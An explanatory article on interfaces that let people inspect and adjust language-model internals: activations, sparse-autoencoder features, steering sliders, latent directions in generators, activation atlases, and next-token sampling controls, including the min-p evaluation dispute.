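# Steering AI models through their internals: interfaces that let people inspect and adjust features, activations and sampling

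## How a prompt becomes text, and where a user can intervene

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or music after training on many examples. Most people control one by typing a request, called a prompt, and typing another if they dislike the result. Between the prompt and the reply, the model computes many intermediate numbers, and software can let people see and change them. Some interfaces display the probabilities of the next word. Others let people browse the patterns that researchers have found inside a network, or give them a slider that makes a draft warmer by altering the model's internal numbers as it runs. Image and music generators allow similar control through latent directions, which are directions in a generator's internal code along which one quality of the output changes. The work draws on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks,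 and on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines.

### From four words to a fifth

Given the prompt "The dog chased the", the software first splits it into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. These four common words would probably make four tokens, and the model's only task is to score the candidates for the fifth.

Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the steps for a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The model looks each token up in a table and fetches a list of numbers for it. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the list for the final "the" can pick up that a dog is doing the chasing. The feed-forward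 part works on each position by itself. Both parts add their result to the list that came in:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + a + f

Here h is the list of numbers at one token, a is what attention contributes and f is what the feed-forward part contributes. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing and layers pass information to each other only through it. It may hold hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. Internal controls depend on this, because anything a person adds to the stream at layer 10 becomes part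 of the input to every later layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by another matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose the vocabulary held only "cat", "ball" and "senator", with invented logits of 4, 3 and 1. The powers are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. A sampling rule then picks one token, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. If it picks "cat", the program appends "cat" to the text and runs the computation again for the next token. A reply of a few hundred words takes a few hundred repetitions.

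A user can intervene at four points as a prompt becomes text: the prompt, the activations, the logits and the sampling rule. (Developers can also change the model's weights through further training, but not in the middle of a draft.) Lowering the logit of "cat" makes that one word less likely, but there is no comparable adjustment for a sadder story, because no single token represents sadness. The sampling rule controls how often unlikely words are chosen, regardless of their meaning. Changing the activations affects the model before it computes the logits, so it can shift the probabilities of thousands of words together, which sometimes amounts to a change in topic or tone. A prompt can ask for any of these changes in words, but the model may not interpret the request as intended.

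Users can also inspect the model at the points where they can intervene. An interface can display the logits from the last layer, or compute them from earlier layers with the logit lens, a 2020 technique that Rai and colleagues review. The logit lens applies the final scoring matrix to activations from a middle layer to show which tokens score highest at that point.

### Why one dial per neuron does not work

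The feed-forward part contains neurons, units that each output one number. Researchers have better access to these neurons than any biologist has to those in a brain. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. The obvious control panel would give users one dial per neuron.

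Neurons are hard to use as controls because they rarely stand for one thing. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A user who adjusted that neuron would affect all four.

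Researchers want to work with features instead. Rai and colleagues use the term loosely for any human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. For the input "dog", these may include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Bricken and colleagues use it more precisely for a direction in activation space, which is a fixed set of proportions across all the numbers in the activation. The feature is strongly present when the activation extends far along that direction. A neuron is the special case in which the direction involves only one number. There is little reason to expect features to line up with single neurons in the residual stream because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space along with the matrices that act on it would not change the model's behavior.

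*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours, represented by only two numbers, to illustrate why a network should mix its features. Two numbers fix a point on a flat sheet, which has room for only two arrows at right angles, but three arrows fit at 120 degrees to one another. Each colour gets one arrow, and its reading is how far the point lies along that arrow. For pure red at strength 1, the red reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5 each, so a rule that treats negative readings as zero recovers the input exactly. If green is added at full strength, the red and green readings both drop to 0.5. If blue is added as well, the arrows cancel and all three readings are zero.

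Superposition means representing more features in a network than it has dimensions, and it helps only when features are sparse, meaning few are present at a time. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained very small networks and found that as features became sparser, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, with some interference between features. Superposition in full-sized models is an inference from such results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), Huben, Cunningham and colleagues call it "one hypothesised cause" of polysemantic neurons.

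Training can also produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each followed by its own token. If the neuron switches on only for the first situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the other situations. The average training loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron switches on for the first two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two situations. This argument, along with their own failed attempts, persuaded the group to stop trying to build language models whose neurons each respond to one thing. They left the model as it was and trained a second network to separate the features mixed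 together in its activations.

### Reading an activation with a dictionary or a probe

That second network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

In this equation, x is the activation and b is a constant offset. Each d is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1, and the matching f(x) is a number, zero or greater, that gives the feature's strength in this activation. The SAE computes each f(x) by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adding a constant, and setting negative results to zero. Training penalises both the squared difference between x and its rebuilt version and the sum of the f values. The second penalty drives most f values to zero. This training does not change the language model.

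Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied most closely a dictionary of 4,096 features. The researcher chooses the number of features, which ranged from 512 to 131,072 across their dictionaries. The GPT-2 autoencoders used in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 features for activations of 768 numbers, and keep only 32 of them for any one activation. This makes an interface much more useful, because a person can look through 32 named features but can't easily interpret 768 raw numbers. After training, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, called a label.

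The equation is approximate, so whatever the dictionary fails to capture does not appear on the screen but still shapes the output. One can remove a feature without losing that remainder by subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original activation, as in the work on narrative mechanisms. Some features also seem to have a more complicated shape than a single straight direction. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and they report that they had found no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder was working.

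A probe is a simpler tool with a narrower use. To build one, a researcher picks a property, such as sarcasm, collects passages with and without it, and trains a small classifier on the model's activations. The linear probe in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the activation by a learned direction, adds up the result and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the property is present. A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for, whereas an SAE may find something nobody had in mind. A probe that scores well shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it when choosing words.

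### Writing to an activation

To find out whether a direction matters to the output, one has to push on it. Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, and in its basic form it is one addition:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

In symbols, h′ = h + αw. The old activation h is the list of numbers that the model computed at some layer for some token. The direction w is another list of the same length, which may come from an SAE's dictionary, a probe or a comparison of two sets of example texts. The strength α is a single number, which a slider would set. If h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α is 5, then h′ is (2, 2, 4.5). Wu and colleagues scale w to length 1, so α alone fixes the size of the push. When α is zero the model runs as usual, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. Some researchers instead clamp the feature, holding it at a chosen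 value however strong it was originally, whereas addition adds the same αw to every activation.

The main hazard is that a push along one direction can also change the readings for others. In the colour example, the three arrows are not at right angles, so a push of 1 towards red also lowers the green and blue readings by 0.5 each. In a real model, a direction may overlap slightly with thousands of others, and later layers respond to all of these changes. Any resulting change in behaviour that the direction's label does not describe is an off-target effect.

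With SAEs, Wu and colleagues use the encoder's weights to detect a feature and the decoder's weights to steer with it. On a panel built this way, the gauge and the knob for "formal tone" would use two different lists of numbers, so someone would need to check that the gauge and knob agree. Bricken and colleagues say that in a good set of features, a person should be able to interpret both what activates a feature and what changing it does, and the two interpretations should be consistent.

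### Handling things, and having to name them

The case for sliders and dials is older than language models. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), Shneiderman tried to explain why users loved certain programs, such as full-screen text editors, spreadsheets and video games. He thought they all kept the object of interest visible, made actions quick, gradual and reversible, and let users act on the object itself instead of typing commands, as older software required. His favourite example was driving. A driver turns the wheel, sees the road swing and corrects, and would not want to type LEFT 30 DEGREES and then a second command to check the car's position.

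In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1985), Hutchins, Hollan and Norman compared two metaphors for an interface, a conversation about a hidden world and a small world in which the user acts. They granted that the second gives up some of language's powers of abstraction. They also named two gaps that a user has to bridge. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the actions a system accepts, and the gulf of evaluation lies between what the system shows and the person's understanding of what happened.

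A chat window nearly closes the gulf of execution, since it accepts any sentence as a command. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that it opens another, the gulf of envisioning, which is the distance between a half-formed wish and a prompt that would get a good result. This gulf includes not knowing what the model can do, how to instruct it, and what to expect back. Standard accounts of interaction assume that the user has already formed an intention, but with a language model, forming the intention is most of the user's work. The paper's example is the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor". The user may want a warm five-minute toast for a best friend's retirement party, with a joke and a word about golf, but has not worked that out, or does not realise that the model needs to be told. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language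 Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core design problem, with users consistently leaving out details the model needs.

People recognize an option they can see more easily than they recall it from memory. Jakob Nielsen's ten usability heuristics include this principle as "recognition rather than recall" (Müller-Birn, 2023, *Heuristic Evaluation*), and UTHealth's *Minimize Memory Load* gives the standard example of menus versus typed commands. A text box requires users to recall what they could ask for. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool that samples several replies to the user's prompt, finds up to three directions along which the activations vary most, labels them and shows them as sliders. Of the study's 16 participants, 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. The group was small and was reporting on prompts they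 never wrote, but the margin is hard to attribute to noise.

Designers should not take the steering wheel analogy too far. A slider of this kind is visible and gradual, and setting it back to zero restores the original computation (and the original text, if the sampling involves no fresh randomness). But in DimSteer each adjustment took about 15 seconds on average, on modest hardware. The slider also changes the text only indirectly, since the model has to write it again after every move. Sliders suit matters of degree, but the writer still has to supply particulars, such as the fact that Taylor is retiring.

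### More control, and more understanding

People who favour internal controls tend to claim that these give users more control and more understanding than conversation does. The two claims need separate tests. Users have more control if they get closer to the result they wanted, or get there more reliably or with less effort, without unrequested changes to the rest of the text. A visible effect is not enough, because almost any direction will change the output if applied strongly enough. Users have more understanding if they can better predict how the model will respond to an input they have not tried, or what a slider will do before they move it. Looking at a page of labelled features may make users feel better informed without improving their predictions.

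A user can steer a model without understanding how it works, and a researcher with an accurate probe may have no way to change what it detects. The alternative to both kinds of interface is a text box, which takes little work to build and accepts any request the user can phrase. Mallavarapu and Gu compared their sliders with a prompt-only version that used the same model and showed changes between drafts in the same way, so that any difference would come from how people controlled the model.

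## Deciding whether the interface is for operating a model or for thinking with it

Someone who turns up the warmth slider on a letter usually wants a warmer letter. They are operating the model, and the finished letter shows whether the interface worked. Someone else might move the same slider to learn what makes prose warm, hoping to write the next letter unaided. They are thinking with the model, and what they can do afterwards shows whether the interface worked. A designer who doesn't know which use to serve will find it hard to decide what the screen should show or how to test it.

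The fullest case for interfaces to think with appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal. Its launch announcement, *Distill* (Carter and Olah, 2017), treated notations, analogies and visualizations as part of the work of science, and the journal's articles included interactive diagrams. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) contrasted two ideas of what computers are for. In cognitive outsourcing, a person asks the machine a question, such as what the best move is on a Go board, and takes the answer. In cognitive transformation, a tool changes the operations and representations people think with, as writing, maps and algebra did. The paper's modern example was Photoshop, whose practised users can think "apply the clone stamp to that layer", which nobody could have thought before the program existed.

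### A slider for boldness

Their main demonstration was a tool that makes letters bolder. A letter drawn on a 64-by-64 grid of pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. The tool used a generative model, trained on more than 50,000 fonts from the web, that describes it with 40 numbers, called the font's latent code. The model turns any such code back into pixels.

To make the slider, the program averages the codes of some bold fonts, averages the codes of some non-bold fonts, and subtracts:

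boldness direction = average code of bold fonts − average code of non-bold fonts

new code = old code + amount × boldness direction

Suppose a code had two numbers instead of 40. If the bold fonts average (3, 1) and the others (1, 2), the direction is (2, −1). If a user's font has the code (0, 4) and they set the amount to a half, the new code is (1, 3.5), and the network draws the font with that code. The real model keeps all its codes the same length, so its addition is slightly more complicated. Steering a language model uses nearly the same arithmetic, but on an activation partway through the network instead of the code for a whole letter. Users could also make their own sliders, such as one for serifs, by dragging five to ten sans-serif fonts into one box and five to ten serif fonts into another.

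The results were crude. At high boldness the edges roughened and the serifs began to disappear, and many capital Qs had no tail. Carter and Nielsen were more interested in how the letters thickened. As an A got bolder, their tool moved the crossbar down and thickened the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, which kept the enclosed space at the top open. Simply adding pixels around every edge would soon have filled it in. Professional designers make the same adjustments as the tool to keep the letter legible, but nobody had written that rule into the program.

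From this they argued that users can take the tool's operations into their own thinking. They made the same claim for a program that draws shoes from rough sketches. People who usually think of shoes as "size 11, black" would practice thinking about a higher top or a sleeker shape, and seeing what follows from each choice. This is plausible, but they gave no evidence from users that it happens.

### The bolded letter or the principle

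Bret Victor, an interface designer, read a draft and objected to most of it. In *Is this the civilization we really want?* (Victor, 2017), he asked whether the tool gave users a bolded font or taught them how to bold one. He argued that a tool for augmenting intelligence must leave people with a better understanding of their field. He borrowed the computer scientist Alan Kay's comparison of a car, which carries its passengers while their muscles wither, with a bicycle, which amplifies the rider's own effort.

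Victor has the stronger argument about the font tool. A user who drags the slider and gets a good bold A has little reason to notice that the crossbar moved. Readers of the essay do learn the principle, but from a few sentences of explanation and pictures comparing naive thickening with a designer's version. The interface could have included that comparison but didn't. Carter and Nielsen came close to conceding this when they wrote that the principle was "merely implicit in the model" and that an interface ought to make it visible.

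Still, Victor's standard is too strict for software in general. Many people need a bold font for a poster and don't want to study type design, and a slider serves them well. People also learn from practice without any explanation, so someone who had bolded a few hundred letters might well learn to keep the A open.

### Principle or average

A learned direction of this kind is the difference between two averages, so it includes whatever separates the two sets of examples, whether or not the user intended it. If the bold fonts in the example were mostly sans-serif, the slider would remove serifs as it made letters bolder. Carter and Nielsen report that in Tom White's work on generated faces, a direction for smiling also made faces look more feminine, because a larger share of the women than of the men in the training images were smiling. They doubted that a single direction could work for every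 font, since designers embolden serif and sans-serif letters differently, and they expected better methods to replace it within a few years. That forecast was wrong, at least for language models, where adding one fixed direction is still the basic form of steering.

The open space in the A comes from both the direction and the network. The direction moves the code towards the region where the bold fonts lie, and the network, trained on designers' work, draws letters there much as designers would. The model has learned a pattern in what designers did, but the pixels don't contain their reason for it, which was legibility. Someone who knows the reason can judge when to ignore the pattern, for instance on a logo two metres high.

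Carter and Nielsen compared such models to scientific theories, which also replace many details with a few variables, as temperature and pressure summarize the motion of molecules. Victor replied that scientists look for facts that don't fit and count even one wrong prediction against a theory, while people who use these models tolerate errors. The tailless Q supports his point. A learned direction is better understood as a hypothesis about what separates two sets of examples. People can learn from it once they have put it into words and checked it.

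### From making letters to inspecting a classifier

Two later Distill articles dealt with concepts about the model itself. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined three techniques that researchers had mostly studied separately and applied them to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Feature visualisation adjusts an image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network, producing an icon of what that part responds to. Attribution estimates how much each part contributed to the answer by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's score rises with that activation. Grouping merges a layer's tens of thousands of neurons into a few sets that are active together.

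A user examining a photograph of a Labrador retriever in the combined interface finds an icon of a floppy ear, hovers over it to see where in the photograph the detector it represents responded, and sees which classes that detector supports.

The article's argument for using icons instead of words matters if an interface is meant to give people new concepts. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in droopiness, length and surroundings, and the label "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Some of what a network detects may have no name. An interface that describes everything in familiar words will have trouble showing anyone an unfamiliar idea. But users have to guess what an icon depicts, and only controlled tests can show how well they guess.

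Grouping has a drawback too. Each photograph needs its own groups, so a user cannot build up a vocabulary from them. Olah and colleagues called their interfaces speculative. They noted that some neurons respond to both cats and cars, that researchers had found many attribution methods unreliable, and that a trustworthy interface should not mislead users about the model.

### A baseball on a grey whale

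In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues set out to show the whole network instead of its response to one picture. They ran a million images through the same classifier and kept the activation from one random patch of each. An algorithm placed these activations on a flat sheet, with similar ones close together. They drew a grid over the sheet, averaged the activations in each cell, and used feature visualisation to make an icon of each average. The resulting map, called an activation atlas, has animal heads in one region, plants in another, and a gradual passage from open water through beach to rocky cliffs.

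They could also limit the map to what separates two classes. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found an icon on the shark side that resembled a baseball. The detector behind it apparently responded both to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. So they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the top answer became "baseball".

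The researchers made ten such patches by hand and tried each on 1,000 images, with patches of random noise for comparison. The handmade patches switched the answer to the intended class in about 2 of 5 images, and in about 1 of 2 when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They acknowledged that computer-optimised patches work far more reliably, but they were interested in these because people had designed them from an understanding of the model.

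This is the best evidence in the three articles that seeing inside a network can give someone a true and surprising idea about it. Hardly anyone would have thought of the baseball, though anyone might guess that noodles would push a frying pan towards "wok", and the noodle patch was one of the weaker ones. But the people who read the map had also built it and chosen which examples to show. They tested only one network and did not compare themselves with people guessing without a map. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries* (2021) later used hand-pasted pictures in a similar way, to check what computer-generated patches had revealed about a classifier.

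An atlas is also hard to learn the way one learns a city. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues warn that the layout can change with the algorithm's settings, that similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of two layers, and that users can learn little from comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. They hoped the map would one day serve as a palette, letting a person dip a brush into "tree" and paint with it. People would then use the atlas to make changes, as they do with the latent sliders that companies later sold.

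### What a user would carry away

One could test whether the font tool teaches a concept by giving one group the tool for an hour and another group a button that returns a finished bold font. Both groups would then embolden a new alphabet by hand. If the group that used the tool left the enclosed spaces open more often, they would have learned something about type. *Cognitive Artifacts*, an essay that discusses Carter and Nielsen, gives the abacus and Arabic numerals as examples of tools that people can internalise in this way and then think better on their own.

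Testing users without the tool may be too strict, however. A Photoshop user's thoughts about layers are real thoughts, even though they make little sense without Photoshop. A less strict test is to let users keep the tool and see whether they can predict its effect on an unfamiliar font, including cases where the slider fails.

The test also needs cases where the concept does not apply. *Transferable XAI* (2026) points out that people can apply too little or too much of an AI explanation to a new system, and that applying too much leads them to misunderstand the new system. Someone who has learned that one image classifier confuses baseballs with sharks should not expect every classifier to do the same.

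### The journal stops and the idea continues

Distill's editors put the journal on hold on 2 July 2021 for one year, with the option of extending the break indefinitely (*Distill Hiatus*, Distill, 2021). ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* page lists no volumes after 2021. The editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. They had each spent 50 hours or more on some early articles. They had to mentor authors and then accept or reject their work. When they published their own articles, critics saw it as a kind of corruption.

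The editors had also stopped believing in the plan behind the journal. Distill (2018) described the journal's main service as legitimising unusual kinds of research work. By 2021 the editors thought that publication in a journal hardly changed how institutions judged such work, and that the real obstacle was the effort and rare mix of scientific and design skill it required. These reasons suggest that interfaces for thinking with a model take a lot of effort and skill to make well, but they don't count against the idea itself.

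*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) lists as an open question whether directions in activation space could teach people new concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports teaching four grandmasters chess concepts from the program AlphaZero. However, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that experts struggled with concepts that clashed with accepted play.

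A more modest version of the idea now has better support. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are most useful when a researcher does not know in advance which concept to look for. One method they describe trains an autoencoder on news headlines, selects the features that predict how many readers engage, and has a language model describe those features in words. It produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an autoencoder, and raters found them more helpful. Researchers can then label the headlines for the concept directly and test it without the activations, so an unreliable feature does less harm than it would in a slider.

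The concepts may be ordinary. A researcher who learns that surprise predicts clicks already knew what surprise is, so the finding falls well short of the new units of thought that Carter and Nielsen had in mind. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the contrary view that the important problems are those where people already know which concept they want to detect or change. Autoencoders have often done worse than simpler methods on those tasks.

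### What to settle before drawing a screen

An interface designer should first ask who the user is, and above all whether that person can tell a good result from a bad one. A type designer would see the ragged serifs and pull the slider back, but Victor feared that ordinary people would end up with ugly fonts. For them, the interface has to supply some of the judgment by showing a comparison or limiting the range. Reading an atlas takes even more skill, and its makers admitted that it can be overwhelming at first glance.

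The designer then needs to state the user's task in a way that someone can check. If the task is "Make this letter less stiff and leave the facts alone," the user already knows which concept to adjust, so a one-line prompt is an alternative to a slider. If it is "Find out what this hiring model reacts to that we haven't thought of," the user doesn't yet have a concept in mind and needs something to browse. If it is "Embolden an alphabet without help," the user is trying to learn a skill, and the interface succeeds only if they eventually stop needing it.

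Whether users mainly need to see a model's internals or change them affects the interface's calculations as well as its layout. Olah and colleagues point out that a designer can group neurons to show what the network detected, what caused its answer, or what would change that answer, and that each aim requires a different calculation. An auditor explaining a decision needs the groups that caused it, while a writer using a slider needs the groups that would change the next draft, along with a quick way to undo an adjustment.

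## Adjusting the probabilities of the next word

The easiest controls to add to an interface take only a few lines of code, because they act after the model has computed a logit (a score) for every token in its vocabulary. The usual ones are temperature, top-k, top-p, min-p, repetition penalties, logit bias and grammar constraints. Each changes logits or removes candidate tokens before the next token is drawn at random.

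### One set of logits under each control

This example reuses the prompt "The dog chased the", now with four candidates and invented logits of 3 for "cat", 2 for "ball", 1 for "squirrel" and 0 for "senator". Softmax turns the logits into the probabilities in the first row of the table.

| Setting | cat | ball | squirrel | senator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment (temperature 1) | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
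| Temperature 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 |
| Top-p of 0.8 (or top-k of 2) | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p of 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5, "cat" used twice already | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.147 | 0.054 |
| Logit bias of +2 on "squirrel" | 0.414 | 0.152 | 0.414 | 0.021 |
| Grammar that allows only "squirrel" or "senator" | 0 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

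Temperature divides every logit by the same number, T, before softmax:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j

Here z is a token's logit. At T = 1, "cat" is about 2.7 times as likely as "ball". At T = 0.5, the gap between their logits doubles, and "cat" becomes 7.4 times as likely as "ball". When T is near zero, the program picks the top token every time, and the text tends to loop because repeating a recent phrase is often the most likely continuation. High temperatures make unsuitable words more likely to be chosen.

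At any temperature, some probability remains on unlikely tokens, because softmax cannot give a token a probability of exactly zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains that thousands of unrealistic continuations each keep a little. Suppose 2 percent of the probability at each step lies on words that make no sense. The chance of writing 100 tokens without drawing one of them is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. Top-k, top-p and min-p therefore cut off the unlikely candidates and rescale the rest to add up to 1. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probability cutoff can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the true distribution that the model approximates.

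Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, but k stays fixed while the number of sensible continuations varies, from very few after "Happy birthday to" to hundreds after "My favourite food is". Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.8, "cat" alone has a probability of only 0.644, so top-p also keeps "ball", which brings the total to 0.881. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after finding that, compared with human writing, top-k produced more predictable text and sampling with no cutoff produced less predictable text. They estimated that the set holding most of the probability usually has between one and a thousand tokens. Top-p works badly at high temperatures, which spread the probability so widely that the set includes many poor candidates.

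Min-p keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With min-p at 0.1, the threshold in the example is 0.064, which removes only "senator". The threshold rises when one token dominates and falls when many are plausible, but a high temperature narrows the gaps between the tokens' probabilities, so more tokens pass.

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A common form, the frequency penalty, subtracts a set amount for each earlier use, while a presence penalty subtracts it only once. If "cat" has a logit of 3 and has appeared twice, a frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers its logit to 2, making it as likely as "ball", whose logit is also 2. These penalties also lower the logits of tokens that need to repeat, such as commas, the main character's name and closing brackets in code.

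Logit bias adds a fixed number to the logit of a chosen token at every step. A bias of +2 multiplies the odds of "squirrel" against any other token by about 7.4, which here makes it as likely as "cat". Logit bias fails mostly because it acts on tokens rather than words or ideas. Banning "squirrel" may still allow "Squirrel" and "squirrels", and banning one piece of a long word can block other words that share the piece. A strong positive bias puts the word in places where it makes no sense, since the bias is the same at every position.

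Grammar-constrained output starts from a formal description of valid output, such as a list of permitted answers or the rules of JSON, a common format for structured data. At each step, the program finds the tokens that could continue a valid output and sets the logits of all others to minus infinity. The result always has the right format, but its content may be false. For example, if a date of birth is required, the model will produce one even if it has no information about the person.

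The constraint can also distort the choice between valid answers. Suppose a form accepts only "Paris" or "Newark". The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4 and "New" 0.6. After "New", it almost always writes "York" and writes "ark" only 1 percent of the time. The program allows "New" because "Newark" begins with it, and then allows only "ark", so 60 percent of runs produce "Newark". If the program had instead let the model write without the constraint and discarded invalid answers, "Newark" would have made up about 1.5 percent of the valid ones.

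### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced the min-p sampler in *Turning Up the Heat* and claimed that it gave better and more varied text than other samplers. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that it did not support the claim.

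The human evaluation fared worst. Participants had rated the quality and diversity of text from min-p, top-p and plain sampling, which has no cutoff, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The published analysis compared only min-p with top-p and left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of all those collected. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 comparisons on the full data, in the high-diversity setting that Nguyen's group had told them to focus on. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 at the usual threshold. But running 12 tests makes a false positive more likely, and after a standard correction for this, min-p was significantly better only in quality against plain sampling at temperature 3.

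Nguyen and colleagues had reached a different conclusion by pooling all the settings into one test. Some of the pooled data came from top-p set to 0.1, which keeps only "cat" in the example above, so it is hardly a fair baseline for diversity.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study with new participants, a longer text, a different rubric and different software. They explained that the first study's software had applied temperature after the cutoff, which reduced the differences between samplers. At temperature 3, a top-p of 0.8 keeps three of the four candidates if the program applies temperature first, but two if it applies the cutoff first, so the same slider positions can give different results in different programs. In the new study, plain sampling and top-p scored near 1 out of 10 at temperature 3, and min-p scored notably higher.

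Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p did better in some of these conditions, but they object that every sampler, including min-p, scored lower there than at more ordinary settings, on diversity as well as quality. This removes the usual reason for choosing a high temperature, which is to get more diverse text. Min-p therefore mostly helps at a setting that users could avoid.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they tested nine small models at 31 temperatures. Min-p did no better than the other samplers when each had the same number of settings to try. They reran the tests after Nguyen's group pointed out a problem with the prompt format, and min-p came out ahead on 2 of 12 models. They also found that in a comparison judged by a language model, the original paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p. Nguyen's group withdrew a claim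 that 54,000 code repositories used min-p, because the figure came from a text search with many false matches.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their reanalysis has limits. It covers only the original evidence and experiments run with the original code, and mathematics scores are weak evidence about fiction. They suspect that all samplers perform about equally when given the same amount of tuning, but want more research before anyone relies on that. This is a reason for an interface to offer one cutoff control instead of three, because users are unlikely to notice a difference that careful raters mostly missed.

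*Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the interaction between the cutoff and temperature. The method finds a steep drop in the sorted logits and removes the tokens below it. Temperature divides all logits by the same number, so the relative sizes of the drops don't change and the cutoff stays in the same place. Sliders for temperature and the cutoff would be easier to learn if they didn't interfere with each other. The paper also reports better text, but the sampler's own developers ran the tests, and the results for min-p changed considerably when they were checked independently.

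### What a setting can and cannot ask for

Temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p never reorder the candidates. If "cat" is ahead of "ball", it stays ahead at every setting, and the controls only change how likely lower-ranked tokens are to be drawn. "Creativity" is a common but poor label for the temperature slider, because raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely everywhere, in the spelling of the heroine's surname as well as in the plot. A higher temperature is useful when a user wants ten different slogans instead of ten near-copies.

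Penalties and biases can reorder the candidates, but only by adjusting individual tokens. For example, a writer who raises the logit of "afraid" to describe a frightened dog might well get "The dog was not afraid". Programs can do better by using a classifier to judge the text so far and reweight the candidates, as the next section describes.

### Showing the probabilities

An interface can also display the probabilities without changing them. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) helps people recognise machine-written text. It runs a language model over a finished passage and checks how highly the model would have ranked each word in it. Words in the top 10 are coloured green, the top 100 yellow, the top 1,000 red and the rest purple. Samplers favour likely words, so generated text comes out mostly green. Text sampled with a top-k of 40 cannot contain any word that the model that generated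 it ranked below 40th, whereas people write such words fairly often.

In the *GLTR* experiment, the colours raised people's rate of detecting fake text from 54 to 72 percent without any training. That is a large gain for such a simple display, but the result dates from the time of GPT-2. *GLTR* depends on having a model similar to the one that wrote the text, and *DeepTrust* (2022), a paper on checking financial news, reports that it does worse on text from models other than GPT-2 and BERT. The colours could also mislead, because human writing full of stock phrases, such as a tenancy agreement, will show a lot of green.

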